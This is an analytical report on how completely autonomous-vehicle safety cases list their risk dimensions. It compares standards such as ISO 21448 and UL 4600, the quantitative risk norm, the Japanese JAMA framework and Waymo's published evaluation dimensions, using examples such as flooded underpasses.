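# Completeness of risk dimensions in autonomous-vehicle safety cases, and how accidents and unforeseen events add new ones

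## Safety cases, hazards and what it means for a list of risks to be complete

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do all the driving in a vehicle, within stated limits. In driverless operation, the vehicle travels on public roads empty or with passengers who have no duty to drive or take over. Waymo carries paying passengers this way. A developer that wants to run such a service has to argue that it is safe enough, usually in a document called a safety case.

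Every safety case depends on a list of the kinds of risk that the developer decided to examine, such as road speed, weather and the severity of possible injuries. Tests show how the system performs against the risks on that list, but much less about risks that nobody thought to include. Situations that no designer anticipated keep arising on public roads.

Regulators have recently given safety cases more weight. On June 24, 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. The safety case is central to the regulation, and manufacturers must demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They must also run audited safety management systems (UN News, 2026). On July 31,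 2026, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a year of public comment on new voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs lists the safety case among the guidance's possible chapters.

### What a safety case argues

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, provides the most widely used definition of a safety case: a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) divides this structure into claims, evidence, and the reasoning that connects them. Its top claim is that the automated driver is safe enough to operate where its developer intends. Engineers split that claim into smaller ones until each is directly supported by evidence such as a test result or a software inspection.

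Wagner and Carlan note that such arguments are usually inductive, meaning that the premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. One premise is that the developer has identified all the relevant hazards. If that is false, the conclusion can be wrong even when the evidence for every other claim is excellent.

The "particular environment" is the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather and other conditions in which the system is designed to drive. A developer might limit the ODD to certain streets, or to daylight. Human operators can enforce such limits fairly easily, as when a pilot sees a storm and decides not to take off. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that a driverless car has to enforce its own limits, including when heavy rain suddenly falls on a day forecast to be sunny. The car then needs to reach a minimal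 risk condition, for instance by stopping somewhere safe.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) treats such exits from the ODD as inevitable on open roads. In its example, an automated truck must detect when it has left its ODD, and the argument depends on correctly determining two attributes, road type and snowfall. A truck that monitored only those two could not detect that it had left its ODD because of, say, standing water. The ODD itself can therefore have gaps, and *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) calls it inherently impossible to define an ODD that describes every situation a vehicle will meet.

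A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and residual risk is the risk that remains after the developer has applied safety measures. The standards allow some residual risk but require "absence of unreasonable risk", where a risk is unreasonable if society's moral standards make it unacceptable in the context. To make this requirement checkable, the developer sets acceptance criteria for judging whether the residual risk is acceptable. For example, a criterion might require the system to match an accident rate per kilometre taken from traffic statistics.

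The definition of harm affects which risks are listed. Koopman and Widen compare the main standards and find that ISO 26262, which covers faults in vehicle electronics, limits harm to physical injury to people, while UL 4600 also includes damage to property and the environment. Neither was written mainly to address stationary cars, but emergency responders in San Francisco reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, often because a car had stopped in the road when it could not determine how to proceed. A developer who counts only crashes as harm could draw up a careful list that omits blocking a fire engine.

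### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 26262 covers harm caused by malfunctions. Its companion, ISO 21448, covers harm that occurs without a malfunction, a subject called "safety of the intended functionality". The 2022 edition (ISO 2022) distinguishes two sources of this harm. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in what the designers asked for; the standard's example is an uncommon road sign that the specification omits, so the system cannot process it. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as the range of a sensor. Either can have no effect until a triggering condition activates it, as when an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes on the highway.

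The standard sorts scenarios, meaning sequences of events on the road, by whether the developer knows about them and whether they make this particular system behave hazardously.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The developer must judge whether the risk in area 2 is acceptable, reduce it where it is not, and show that the risk left in area 3 is low enough. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, stress that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. One unknown scenario that is common and deadly can add more risk than thousands that are harmless or very rare, so a shrinking area 3 is weak evidence of safety unless the developer also knows something about how often the scenarios left in it occur.

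*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) calls moving a scenario from area 3 to area 2 hazard identification, and moving it from area 2 to area 1 hazard mitigation. Once a scenario has been encountered, identifying the hazard still requires someone to notice that the behaviour was hazardous, work out which condition triggered it, and describe the scenario well enough for engineers to reproduce it. Engineers then mitigate the hazard by changing the system or tightening the ODD, and test that the change works.

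A gap in the list does harm when an engineer describes an event, because the description can leave out the hazard. Suppose a car stalls in deep water during a storm, and the developer's scenario format has a field for rain but none for water on the road. An engineer may record the event as "heavy rain" and replay it in simulation with heavy rain and a wet surface. The simulated car drives through without trouble, so the company doesn't recognize that it has encountered a hazard missing from its list.

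ISO 21448 offers several methods for finding unknown scenarios before release, one of which is to vary the relevant scenario parameters systematically or at random. This works well for finding unexpected combinations of parameters the developer has already identified, but it can't vary a parameter the developer has missed. The standard partly addresses such omissions, according to Reichenbächer and colleagues, by requiring the developer to set up field monitoring before release and to reconsider the risk evaluation if previously unidentified hazards turn up.

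Koopman and Widen object that the standard still presumes a system is free of unreasonable risk on the day of release. If real roads present a very large number of hazards that are each very rare (a heavy tail), a substantial part of the total risk may remain after any affordable amount of testing. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer, 2023) objects that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk but no metric for how completely a set of scenarios represents the real world, which leaves manufacturers unsure when they may release a system.

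### Dimension completeness and coverage

A risk dimension is an attribute along which a safety case requires risk to be examined. Some dimensions are scenario parameters, which describe the driving situation and which a tester can vary. Birkemeyer and colleagues give the example of a car driving through a city at 20 to 60 km/h while a pedestrian crosses at 2 to 6 km/h. Each speed is a parameter with a range, and picking one value from each range produces a concrete test. Other dimensions are evaluation dimensions, which describe how to judge the result. Examples are injury severity and whether the ADS or another road user started the conflict, both among the five dimensions that Waymo published in 2023.

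A developer that leaves out a scenario parameter never runs certain tests, and one that leaves out an evaluation dimension misreads the outcomes of tests it does run. For example, if the developer scores only collisions, a simulated robotaxi that stops in front of a fire station and hits nothing will pass, even though it could block fire engines.

Dimension completeness is the property that no risk dimension that matters is missing from the list. Coverage is the share of the space defined by the listed dimensions that the developer has tested or analysed. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, define coverage precisely for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They divide the range of each parameter into bins, form every combination of bins, and strike out the combinations that are impossible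 or not critical to safety. A remaining combination counts as covered once at least one executed scenario falls inside it. With $\mathcal{B}$ as the set of remaining combinations,

$$r_{\text{cov}} = \frac{|\mathcal{B}_{\text{covered}}|}{|\mathcal{B}|}$$

and the goal is $r_{\text{cov}} = 1$.

A developer might list five rain intensities and six speed bands, then test all 30 combinations on roads without standing water. Coverage of the list would be 100%, but the list has no entry for the depth of water on the road, which can reach half a metre in a dip under a bridge even when no rain is falling. Rain intensity is a poor substitute for depth because depth also depends on drainage, slope and how long ago the rain began.

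If the developer adds water depth to the list, with four bins from "none" upwards, the space grows to 120 combinations. The old tests fill 30 of them, so coverage drops to 25%, although no test result has changed. The earlier figure was correct for the shorter list, but the developer could not have learned from it that the list was missing a dimension.

Stefani and colleagues call full coverage of the listed space a prerequisite for correct behaviour but not a guarantee of it, because a test can fall in a bin without triggering the fault there. The terminology can also mislead, because European aviation guidance uses "completeness" to mean thorough verification inside a defined ODD, which this section calls coverage.

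Gansch and Adee (2023) draw much the same distinction from theory in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, using the example of astronomers modelling two planets. If the astronomers know the planets' masses only roughly, they face epistemic uncertainty, which more observation will reduce. If the model lacks a third planet, they face ontological uncertainty and have to rebuild the model, because better estimates for the first two planets will not help. Gansch and Adee argue that developers of driverless cars can never disregard ontological uncertainty entirely, and that observation in the field deals with it better than redundant components do, since designers can only build in what they already know.

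The standards do not claim to supply a complete list either. UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, from UL Standards & Engagement, contains long lists of prompts for safety engineers, but its scope describes the requirements as necessary and "possibly not sufficient", and design teams are expected to add items for their own operational design domain (ODD). Waymo is more confident. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) lists three assumptions behind the company's approach, one of which is that Waymo can define a minimum set of dimensions with which to "state completeness" of its acceptance criteria.

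### Three kinds of incident

Suppose a driverless car enters a flooded underpass and stalls, a danger Waymo faced in the 2026 floods. Three different things might have gone wrong at the developer.

1. A dimension was missing. The list had no entry for water depth.
2. The dimensions were listed, but a value or combination was not handled. The developer had tested shallow water by day and deep water by day, say, and never deep water at night, when the surface looks like wet asphalt.
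3. The problem was known and the fix failed. The developer had already seen cars drive into deep water and had sent out a software change, which did not keep this car out.

The four areas of ISO 21448 do not fully separate missing dimensions, unhandled combinations and failed fixes. Missing dimensions and unhandled combinations both fall in area 3, which covers unknown hazardous scenarios. A failed fix belongs in area 2 (known hazardous scenarios), although the developer may have been counting it in area 1 (known scenarios that are not hazardous).

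If a dimension is missing, the developer must add it to the list and then re-examine the old evidence, because every earlier test was run at some value of that dimension that nobody recorded. The car may also need a way to measure it. The developer should also ask why its method of building the list missed water depth, since the same method may have missed other dimensions. An unhandled combination needs none of these steps. Engineers can leave the list as it is and test the combination, improve how the system handles it, or exclude those conditions from the ODD.

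When a fix fails, the hazard is already known, so searching for more hazards adds little. The questions that need attention are why the verification tests passed the fix, whether it reached every vehicle, and whether the cars should keep running in the meantime. Wagner and Carlan argue that when events on the road contradict a claim in the safety case, the response may have to include grounding the fleet until engineers find the cause. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) also counts the ability to ground a fleet as part of a good safety culture.

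If a developer mistakes a missing dimension for an unhandled combination, it will run more rain tests and report better coverage, but its cars will keep driving into water.

A missing dimension is not always easy to tell from an unhandled value. If the list has an entry for "road surface" with the values dry, wet and icy, "flooded" could be counted as a missing value of that dimension. With an entry as broad as "weather", hardly anything would count as a missing dimension. A dimension is best counted as missing when the parameters in the developer's own tests could not have described the situation. Gansch and Adee acknowledge that their two kinds of uncertainty are similarly hard to separate, and suggest surprise as a rough guide.

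Applying that test takes information that outsiders rarely have. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that followed a long articulated bus, tracked the front half, ignored the rear half and ran into it. The developer may have had no entry for articulated vehicles in its list of dimensions. It may have had one but never tested that manoeuvre at that distance, or its engineers may have already known of the tracking fault and tried to correct it. An outside observer would see the same collision in each case. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the developer's list, test records and change log as they stood before the crash, because an insufficiency that was unknown then may be well known a few months later.

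Developers seldom publish that material. Favarò and colleagues say their account of Waymo's approach is a methods paper, not an exposition of the safety case itself. Outsiders can judge a repeated problem with more confidence when the company had already publicly announced a fix, because the announcement shows that the company knew about the problem by that date.

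## Arguments that a list is complete because of how it was built

No amount of driving can prove that a list of risks is complete, since a new risk may appear in the next mile. Some engineers therefore argue that their list is complete because they built it by dividing up all the possibilities, so whatever happens must fall under one of its entries.

### Hazard analysis under ISO 26262

Conventional car engineering already relies on a complete list. ISO 26262 requires a hazard analysis and risk assessment early in the design of any electronic function that could hurt someone. Engineers list the ways the function can malfunction, such as brakes that respond too weakly, and the operational situations the car might be in when it does, such as a motorway in the rain or a crowded car park.

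A hazardous event is a malfunction that could cause harm, paired with a situation. *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) describes how engineers rate each event on three scales: the severity of the possible harm, the car's exposure to that situation, and controllability, meaning how well the driver or other people could still prevent the harm. The ratings determine an integrity level, which sets how strict the later engineering has to be. Engineers write top-level requirements, called safety goals, for the events that need further risk reduction.

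If the list omits a hazardous event, the safety goals and all the work that follows may omit it too. The standard therefore requires the manufacturer to argue in writing that the set of safety goals is complete, and the reviewers must have the highest degree of independence that the standard defines. Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Quantitative Risk Norm* that a set of safety goals is complete if meeting all of them makes the function safe.

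With a human driver, the list has a natural end because the driver expects only a limited service from each function. For example, if a fault limits braking to 4 m/s² on dry asphalt, engineers can estimate from driving statistics how often drivers need to brake harder than that, and rate the hazard accordingly.

A driverless car has a much broader task, which Warg and colleagues summarize as "drive safely from point A to B". Any circumstance of the journey could affect whether the car does this safely. Ten attributes with four values each give more than a million situations, and an eleventh would quadruple the number. Warg and colleagues call the number of situations "virtually infinite" unless the ODD is very limited. Computers can handle long lists, so the larger problem is that engineers have no way to know when to stop adding attributes.

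Driverless cars also undermine the exposure and controllability ratings. A car that detects that its brakes are weak can slow down and leave a larger gap, and one that avoids braking harder than 3 m/s² for comfort will rarely need to exceed 4 m/s². Exposure to dangerous situations therefore depends on design choices that the analysis was supposed to guide, and Warg and colleagues warn that this can make the reasoning circular. Controllability loses much of its meaning because passengers will not be ready to take over.

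### The quantitative risk norm

Warg and colleagues, from a Swedish research institute and companies including Volvo and Zenuity, propose a four-step method that starts from outcomes instead of situations.

1. The developer divides consequences into classes by severity and sets a limit on how often each may occur. The example in the paper has three classes for injuries and three for lesser trouble, such as dented bodywork or a frightened pedestrian.
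2. The developer sorts all possible incidents into types, mostly by what the car interacts with and how. For a collision, the type specifies a range of impact speeds. For a near miss, it specifies a distance and a relative speed.
3. The developer estimates what share of each type ends in each consequence class. In one illustration, 70% of low-speed collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users cause light injuries and 30% cause moderate ones.
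4. The developer gives each type a maximum frequency, chosen so that the totals stay within the limits from step 1. Each maximum becomes a safety goal.

If $f_k$ is the maximum frequency of incident type $k$, $p_{jk}$ is the share of those incidents that lead to consequence class $j$, and $F_j$ is the limit for that class, the developer needs

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} p_{jk}\, f_k \le F_j \quad \text{for every class } j.$$

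A typical safety goal would be that collisions with vulnerable road users at impact speeds below 10 km/h happen less often than a stated frequency. The goal specifies no weather, road type or malfunction, so nobody has to list driving situations to write it. The developer can meet it with better sensors, slower driving or a narrower ODD.

Warg and colleagues claim that this makes completeness provable. If the incident types don't overlap and together cover everything, then "every theoretically possible incident belongs to one of the defined incident types", and the set of safety goals is complete by definition. They also accept that an incident outside the classification would make the safety argument flawed.

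An invented example shows how serious an omission can be. Suppose the limit for severe injuries is 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one per 100 million hours of driving. The developer has identified two incident types: collisions with pedestrians (A) and collisions with other cars (B). It has overlooked type C, in which passengers come to harm without a collision because the car has stopped somewhere dangerous.

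| Incident type | Frequency per hour | Share with severe injury | Severe injuries per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 30% | 0.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| B | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 10% | 0.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| **A and B** | | | **1.0 × 10⁻⁸** |
| C (overlooked) | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 20% | 0.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| **A, B and C** | | | **1.2 × 10⁻⁸** |

Types A and B use up the limit exactly, so the developer concludes that the car is just safe enough, but the real rate of severe injuries is 20% above the limit. The developer might not find out for a long time, because a fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would meet a type C incident about once every 1,000 days.

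Defenders of the method could reply that a proper classification would have included a type called "all other incidents", which would have caught type C. That type would make the classification exhaustive, but the developer would still have to estimate its frequency and severity share. Suppose the developer reserves 0.2 × 10⁻⁸ severe injuries per hour for it and makes room by cutting type A by a third. The total is then right if the estimate is right. If 60% of type C incidents cause severe injury instead of 20%, the total comes to 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, 40% over the limit.

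Warg and colleagues acknowledge that induced incidents, which the driverless car causes between other road users, are harder to define than its own collisions. They also acknowledge assuming, without proof, that an incident with more than two parties can count as the sum of several two-party incidents. In *ESPLANADE*, the final report of the research project behind the method, Warg (2020) writes that the project's methods "should not be seen as complete".

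The paper contains a good example of a missing evaluation dimension. If children turned out to be harder to avoid than adults, a developer could meet the limit for deaths with a set of goals under which every person killed is a child. The paper describes this as unacceptable, and surely most people would agree. Yet the sum above would not reveal the problem, because it counts deaths by severity and ignores who dies. The paper identifies the problem through ethical reasoning, without using the exhaustive classification.

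### Dividing the driving task by physical principles

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) divides up causes instead of outcomes. The association is dissatisfied with scenario databases compiled from recorded traffic and accidents, such as the German PEGASUS project's, because their coverage depends on the amount of data collected and public recordings often don't show why a sensor failed or a car skidded.

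The association starts from the driving task. A car has to perceive its surroundings, decide on a path and speed, and operate its brakes, steering and motor, so any disturbance to driving must affect perception, decision or operation. The framework calls these perception disturbances, traffic disturbances and vehicle-dynamics disturbances (problems in controlling the vehicle), respectively. Physical principles are supposed to make the list of disturbances in each category finite and, in the association's words, "systematically comprehensive".

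Geometry limits the list of traffic disturbances. The association distinguishes four kinds of road section: plain road, merge, branch and intersection. On each, the driverless car has two possible manoeuvres, and other vehicles can go straight, change lanes or turn. Removing impossible combinations leaves 58 basic scenarios for encounters with another vehicle. In one, the driverless car keeps its lane on a plain road and another car cuts in. The association then uses traffic data to set realistic ranges for speeds and distances. Pedestrians add eight more scenarios.

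For perception, the limits come from how sensors work. A radar signal has a frequency, a phase and an amplitude. Anything that disturbs the signal from an object must change one of these, or else add noise or unwanted signals from elsewhere. The association builds a large matrix for each sensor, with factors such as rain, mud, insects and crash barriers in the rows and the mechanisms by which they disturb the signal in the columns. Testers can pick one factor to represent all those that work through the same mechanism, as long as they test it at least as severely as the ODD requires.

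Vehicle dynamics depends only on forces on the car's body and forces through its tyres. The association calculates how much of the available grip the driverless car is using and requires it to stay under control up to 75%. Above that, it considers loss of control unpreventable and asks only that the car reduce the harm, for instance by braking as hard as it can.

This approach has an advantage over listing situations because many causes share a few mechanisms. For example, if volcanic ash weakens the return signal of a lidar (a laser distance sensor) in the same way as dense fog, a sufficiently severe fog test may cover ash even if nobody thought of it.

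However, the physical limits on what can happen to a signal have little bearing on what the signal means. A camera can capture a police officer's hand gesture in perfect focus, and the car can still misinterpret it. The framework divides traffic information into traffic lights, signs and road markings, which leaves no obvious place for hand gestures.

The lower levels of the branches also depend more on experience than on physics. Under forces on the car's body, the association lists road geometry and wind. Deep water can push or even lift a car, so physically it belongs in the same group, but the association doesn't list it there. The framework excludes flooding and disaster-level storms from the evaluation because it assumes road authorities will restrict or close roads then. The framework's classification of sensor disturbances also includes a group called "other disturbances" for factors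 that fit nowhere else.

The framework's scope also protects its claim to completeness. The association evaluates only events that are both reasonably foreseeable and preventable, so an event that nobody foresaw falls outside the scope and doesn't count as a gap in the list. The association does want developers to collect such events and learn from them, and it expects the range of foreseeable events to grow as they do.

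Japan also led the work on ISO 34502, an international standard that uses the same three kinds of disturbance. It is narrower than the current Japanese framework, which also covers ordinary roads. According to BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*, the standard applies to limited-access highways and does not address misuse, the human-vehicle interface, or cybersecurity. A developer could follow the standard completely and still need other methods for a robotaxi in a city.

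The Japanese argument, unlike most arguments from construction, has been checked against outside data. The association tried to fit accident records from three countries into its traffic scenarios.

- **Germany:** 6,787 of 7,567 accidents on controlled-access highways fitted, or about 90%. Another 49 involved road features missing from the scenarios, which the association had based on Japanese road rules. (The framework gives their share as 0.006%, but the correct figure is 0.65%.) The remaining 731 involved things like wrong-way driving, illegal parking, obstacles and animals.
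- **United States:** 6 of the 16 types of pre-crash situation on such highways fitted. The association attributes the other ten mainly to illegal behaviour or unpreventable events.
- **Japan:** 99.89% of about a million vehicle-to-vehicle accident scenes fitted.

The Japanese figure is the least informative. The analysts left out single-vehicle accidents and sorted the rest under headings as broad as "going straight" and "turning". Almost any collision between two vehicles fits such a scheme if the record has enough detail, and the scenes that didn't fit lacked that detail. The German and American comparisons were harder tests, and they revealed gaps that were foreseeable, such as wrong-way drivers and animals on the road.

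All three comparisons use accidents from ordinary traffic, so they can't reveal dangers that only driverless cars pose, such as the stopped robotaxis that got in the way of emergency responders in San Francisco.

### Four states, six layers and the ODD taxonomies

MISRA, a British consortium best known for its rules on writing safe software for cars, takes a more modest approach. *A Structured Argument for Assuring Safety of the Intended Functionality (SOTIF)* (Birch, Blackburn and colleagues, 2020) defines four states using two yes-or-no questions: is the automated function active, and is the vehicle inside its ODD?

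| | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| **Function active** | State 1 | State 2 |
| **Function inactive** | State 3 | State 4 |

Their example is a function that drives the car in highway traffic jams. If visibility suddenly drops, the car moves from state 1 to state 2, and the developer has to argue that the car will detect this in time and then either hand control to an alert driver or reach a minimal risk condition. The model includes eight transitions between states and leaves out the four that would require both answers to change at exactly the same moment, which Birch and colleagues consider very unlikely.

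The four states are logically exhaustive, and they could well remind a developer of a transition it had forgotten. But for each state the developer must also show that no hazardous event presents an unreasonable risk, and the argument only refers to a numbered list of these events, which the developer has to supply. The model doesn't help much with a missing dimension, either. If the ODD has no entry for standing water, a car in half a metre of water is still in state 1. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) says only that the model is meant "to help reason about completeness".

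The six-layer model, which came out of German research on test scenarios, organizes descriptions of traffic. Its layers are the road network with its signs and signals, roadside structures, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, environmental conditions, and digital information. Engineers can assign a factor such as water depth to one of these layers once they think of it, but the model doesn't ensure that they will.

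ODD taxonomies go into more detail. The British specification PAS 1883 and the international standard ISO 34503 both divide operating conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as traffic, and list more specific attributes under each. PAS 1883 describes its taxonomy as a minimum. In ISO 34503's definition of an operational domain, quoted by the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association, the conditions include but are "not limited to" the kinds named. These taxonomies are useful as checklists because they may include an attribute that a developer forgot.

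Of these schemes, only the risk norm and the Japanese framework are presented as giving a complete list. In MISRA's model, only the set of four states is complete, and the six-layer model and the ODD taxonomies come with no proof of completeness.

### The remainder class

Dividing things into "A" and "not A" always covers every case. For example, every harmful incident is either a collision with another road user or something else, and no future event could prove this wrong. An engineer can test collisions by choosing a road user, a speed and an angle, but cannot test "something else" until somebody thinks of a specific danger, such as a car stalling in deep water. Giving that danger its own class still leaves a new, slightly smaller "something else".

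Some divisions avoid this problem because they split a single known quantity. If a developer sorts impact speeds into below 10 km/h, 10 to 70 km/h and above 70 km/h, the classes are exhaustive and every one of them can be tested. But a list of object types, such as pedestrians, cyclists, cars, trucks and animals, can only become exhaustive by ending in "other objects". A developer can therefore easily make the classes exhaustive along a dimension it already has, but this does not show whether it has all the dimensions.

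The remainder class, "all other incidents", even fails both criteria that Warg and colleagues set for their own incident types. A developer must be able to show how much each type contributes to each consequence class, and each type must give engineers meaningful input for more detailed requirements.

Safety engineers have a standard place to address this problem, called a "side claim". In their templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) attach one to each step that splits a claim into parts. The side claim must justify why proving the parts is enough to prove the whole. They note that outlines of safety cases often omit it to save space, although a real case would have to state and justify it. For a list of hazards, the developer would have to defend the list's completeness in the side claim, so omitting it hides the weakest step in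 the argument.

Even a split with no gaps or overlaps may not be enough to support the overall claim. MISRA divides the claim that road transport is safe into claims about the vehicle, its users, and the infrastructure and supporting services. It warns that all three can be true while the overall claim is false, either because of how the parts interact or because one organization made a wrong assumption about another's work. The Japanese framework excludes flooding based on a similar assumption about the road authority. If the authority doesn't close an underpass in time, a car may drive into deep water even though its developer tested everything the framework requires.

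Defenders of the risk norm can answer much of this criticism by pointing out that an exhaustive classification of outcomes doesn't need a list of causes. A person who dies in a collision and a person who drowns in a stalled car both count towards the limit on deaths, whether or not anyone foresaw the drowning. The developer can therefore define "safe enough" without predicting everything that might go wrong. Warg and colleagues keep the analysis of scenarios but move it to the design stage, where engineers work out how to meet the limits.

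The reply succeeds for the safety goals, but a safety case also has to show that the car meets them, and that evidence can still depend on an incomplete list. Before release, a developer can't observe how often its cars will cause severe injuries over the next 100 million hours, so it has to estimate this from tests and simulations, which need scenario parameters. If water depth is missing from the parameters, the estimate leaves out drownings, even though the limit includes them.

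Warg and colleagues argue similarly that a driverless car can be safe by definition. If its specification is simply to drive safely from A to B, any unsafe behaviour deviates from the specification, so they see no need for a separate analysis of whether the intended function is safe. This is true of the one-line specification, but to build a car, engineers have to turn it into requirements for sensors, software and driving behaviour. They can omit a requirement about deep water at that step just as easily.

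Outcome classes can be incomplete too. For example, a count of injuries could miss the harm done by blocking an ambulance. Warg and colleagues' lesser consequence classes could include such delays, but only if someone adds them.

The outcome approach is most useful once the cars are on the road. A developer that counts every injury, whatever its cause, can notice that the total is too high even when its list of causes has a gap, but only after people have been hurt.

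## The dimension sets that developers and critics have published

Waymo, the driverless-truck company Aurora and two critics of the industry have each published a set of dimensions for judging whether a driverless vehicle is safe enough. They justify their sets with experience, existing standards and examples of harm that a shorter list would miss, but none offers a proof of completeness like the one for the quantitative risk norm.

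### Waymo's hazards and assumptions

Waymo's safety case has to show that its robotaxi service poses no unreasonable risk. In the company's 2023 methods paper, Favarò and colleagues begin by sorting hazards into three classes. Architectural hazards come from the design of the vehicle, such as a blind spot caused by the placement of its sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as getting too close to other road users. In-service operational hazards come from running a fleet, such as a malicious person getting into a car.

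Waymo defines in-service operational hazards partly as those that "do not belong to the other two categories", which makes them a catch-all class, like "all other incidents" in the risk norm. The three classes also overlap, since an electronic fault can make a car drive badly. Waymo keeps the classes because they help it divide work among its teams.

The company then sets acceptance criteria for each class, and the paper lists three assumptions behind this step.

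1. Waymo can identify a "sufficiently exhaustive" list of hazards that fits within the three classes.
2. It can find measurable indicators for each type of hazard and base acceptance criteria on them.
3. It can define the minimum set of dimensions needed to "state completeness" of the criteria.

Waymo relies on ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and a cybersecurity standard for the list of hazards and the indicators. It traces each known hazard along a causal chain from a triggering condition to hazardous behaviour to harm, which occurs if someone is exposed and nobody regains control in time. An indicator can measure any link in this chain. Collision counts measure the last link, while indicators for earlier links give earlier warnings. According to the paper, however, engineers can map the chain only for hazards they already know.

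The assumption about completeness is different because no standard supplies the dimensions. Waymo had to choose them itself.

### The five behavioural dimensions

Waymo worked out its dimensions in detail for behavioural hazards, with collisions as the main example.

| Dimension | Values | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Severity potential | Minor to maximal harm | Long-standing safety practice |
| Conflict role | Initiator or responder | Recent work on standards |
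| Behavioural capability | Regulatory compliance, conflict avoidance, collision avoidance | ISO 21448 and work by the EU and UN |
| Functionality status | Nominal or degraded | Long-standing practice on faults |
| Level of aggregation | Single event or aggregate | Waymo's view that both are needed |

Severity can be scored on a medical scale from 1 (minor injury) to 6 (maximal). Waymo does not currently count disability or years of life lost, though it says the severity dimension could expand to include them. In a conflict, the initiator is the road user who first does something surprising, and the responder is the one who has to act on it. Conflict avoidance means staying out of conflicts, while collision avoidance means getting out of them without a crash.

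A degraded system is one with a fault, and Waymo admits that acceptance criteria for such systems are hard to set. A failure of the driving software may have no equivalent in human driving, and even for a burst tyre, which does, data are scarce. The level of aggregation matters because a good average can hide one unacceptable event. For example, a fleet might have a low crash rate overall and still handle one junction dangerously.

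All five are evaluation dimensions, so water depth, rainfall and speed belong in the ODD and the test scenarios instead. Waymo could therefore have a complete set of evaluation dimensions and still have no entry for standing water.

A flooded underpass also fits the five awkwardly. A car that drives into deep water on an empty road surprises no other road user, so it is neither an initiator nor a responder as Waymo defines them. Waymo could broaden the definitions, since it describes collisions as a starting point and the framework as general, but someone would first have to notice the problem.

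The paper justifies the set by saying that "our experience has led us" to these five attributes as a baseline. It cites support for each one but doesn't argue that a sixth is unnecessary. Plausible additions include the identity of the victim, which the quantitative risk norm also leaves out, and the number of cars that fail at once. A hundred robotaxis stopped together by one bad software update can paralyse a district, which a hundred separate stops over a year cannot do.

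Waymo uses different sets of dimensions for different classes of hazard. For architectural and operational hazards, a later Waymo paper keeps severity, functionality status and aggregation, but replaces conflict role and behavioural capability with lists of subjects such as sensing hardware, rider interaction and depot management.

### Mapping a test onto the dimensions

The 2023 paper illustrates the dimensions with collision avoidance testing, a method that compares Waymo's software with a model of an attentive human driver in conflicts that other road users start. The method covers collision avoidance in the responder role, with a fully working system, at the aggregate level. It covers severities from low to potentially high, but the evidence is weaker at the high end.

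The four dimensions other than severity have 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations of values, and collision avoidance testing covers one of them. Because some combinations matter far more than others, this count doesn't measure how much of the risk the testing covers. Waymo needs other methods to cover conflicts that its car starts, obedience to traffic law, early avoidance of conflicts, driving with a fault, and the judgement of single events.

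Several methods may cover the same combination, and Waymo counts the overlap as added confidence. But the company has published this detailed map only for collision avoidance testing. Outsiders can't tell whether any of the 24 combinations has only weak evidence or none at all.

Even a full map would show only coverage of these combinations, not dimension completeness.

### The credibility assessment

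Waymo checks the argument in its safety case with a "case credibility assessment." For each method, it claims that the acceptance criterion explicitly tests driverless performance and is mapped to the relevant dimensions. It supports this claim with two subclaims, that the criterion is reasonable and that the method provides credible evidence that the system meets it.

Waymo assesses the evidence on two criteria, confidence and coverage. Confidence depends on how rigorous the engineering is and how consistently staff follow the process. Coverage is the breadth of an analysis, which should include "everything that is necessary and nothing that isn't". For a simulation study, engineers would have to argue that the scenarios represent the roads where the cars will drive.

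Waymo checks whether each criterion is reasonable. It separately assesses the argument by checking whether the whole set of criteria is suitable, meaning that it is logically sound and supports the top-level goal. Reviewers should notice a missing evaluation dimension at this stage, because they can find every method thorough and still conclude that together the methods leave something out. A side claim serves the same purpose in other safety arguments.

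Waymo's template should help such a reviewer because it has a column for limitations and another for counter-arguments, where the writers must name alternatives and explain why they rejected them. Favarò and colleagues added these columns in response to the criticism that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. It should also help that the team that writes the case is separate from the teams that own the methods, and that a further reviewer checks for bias.

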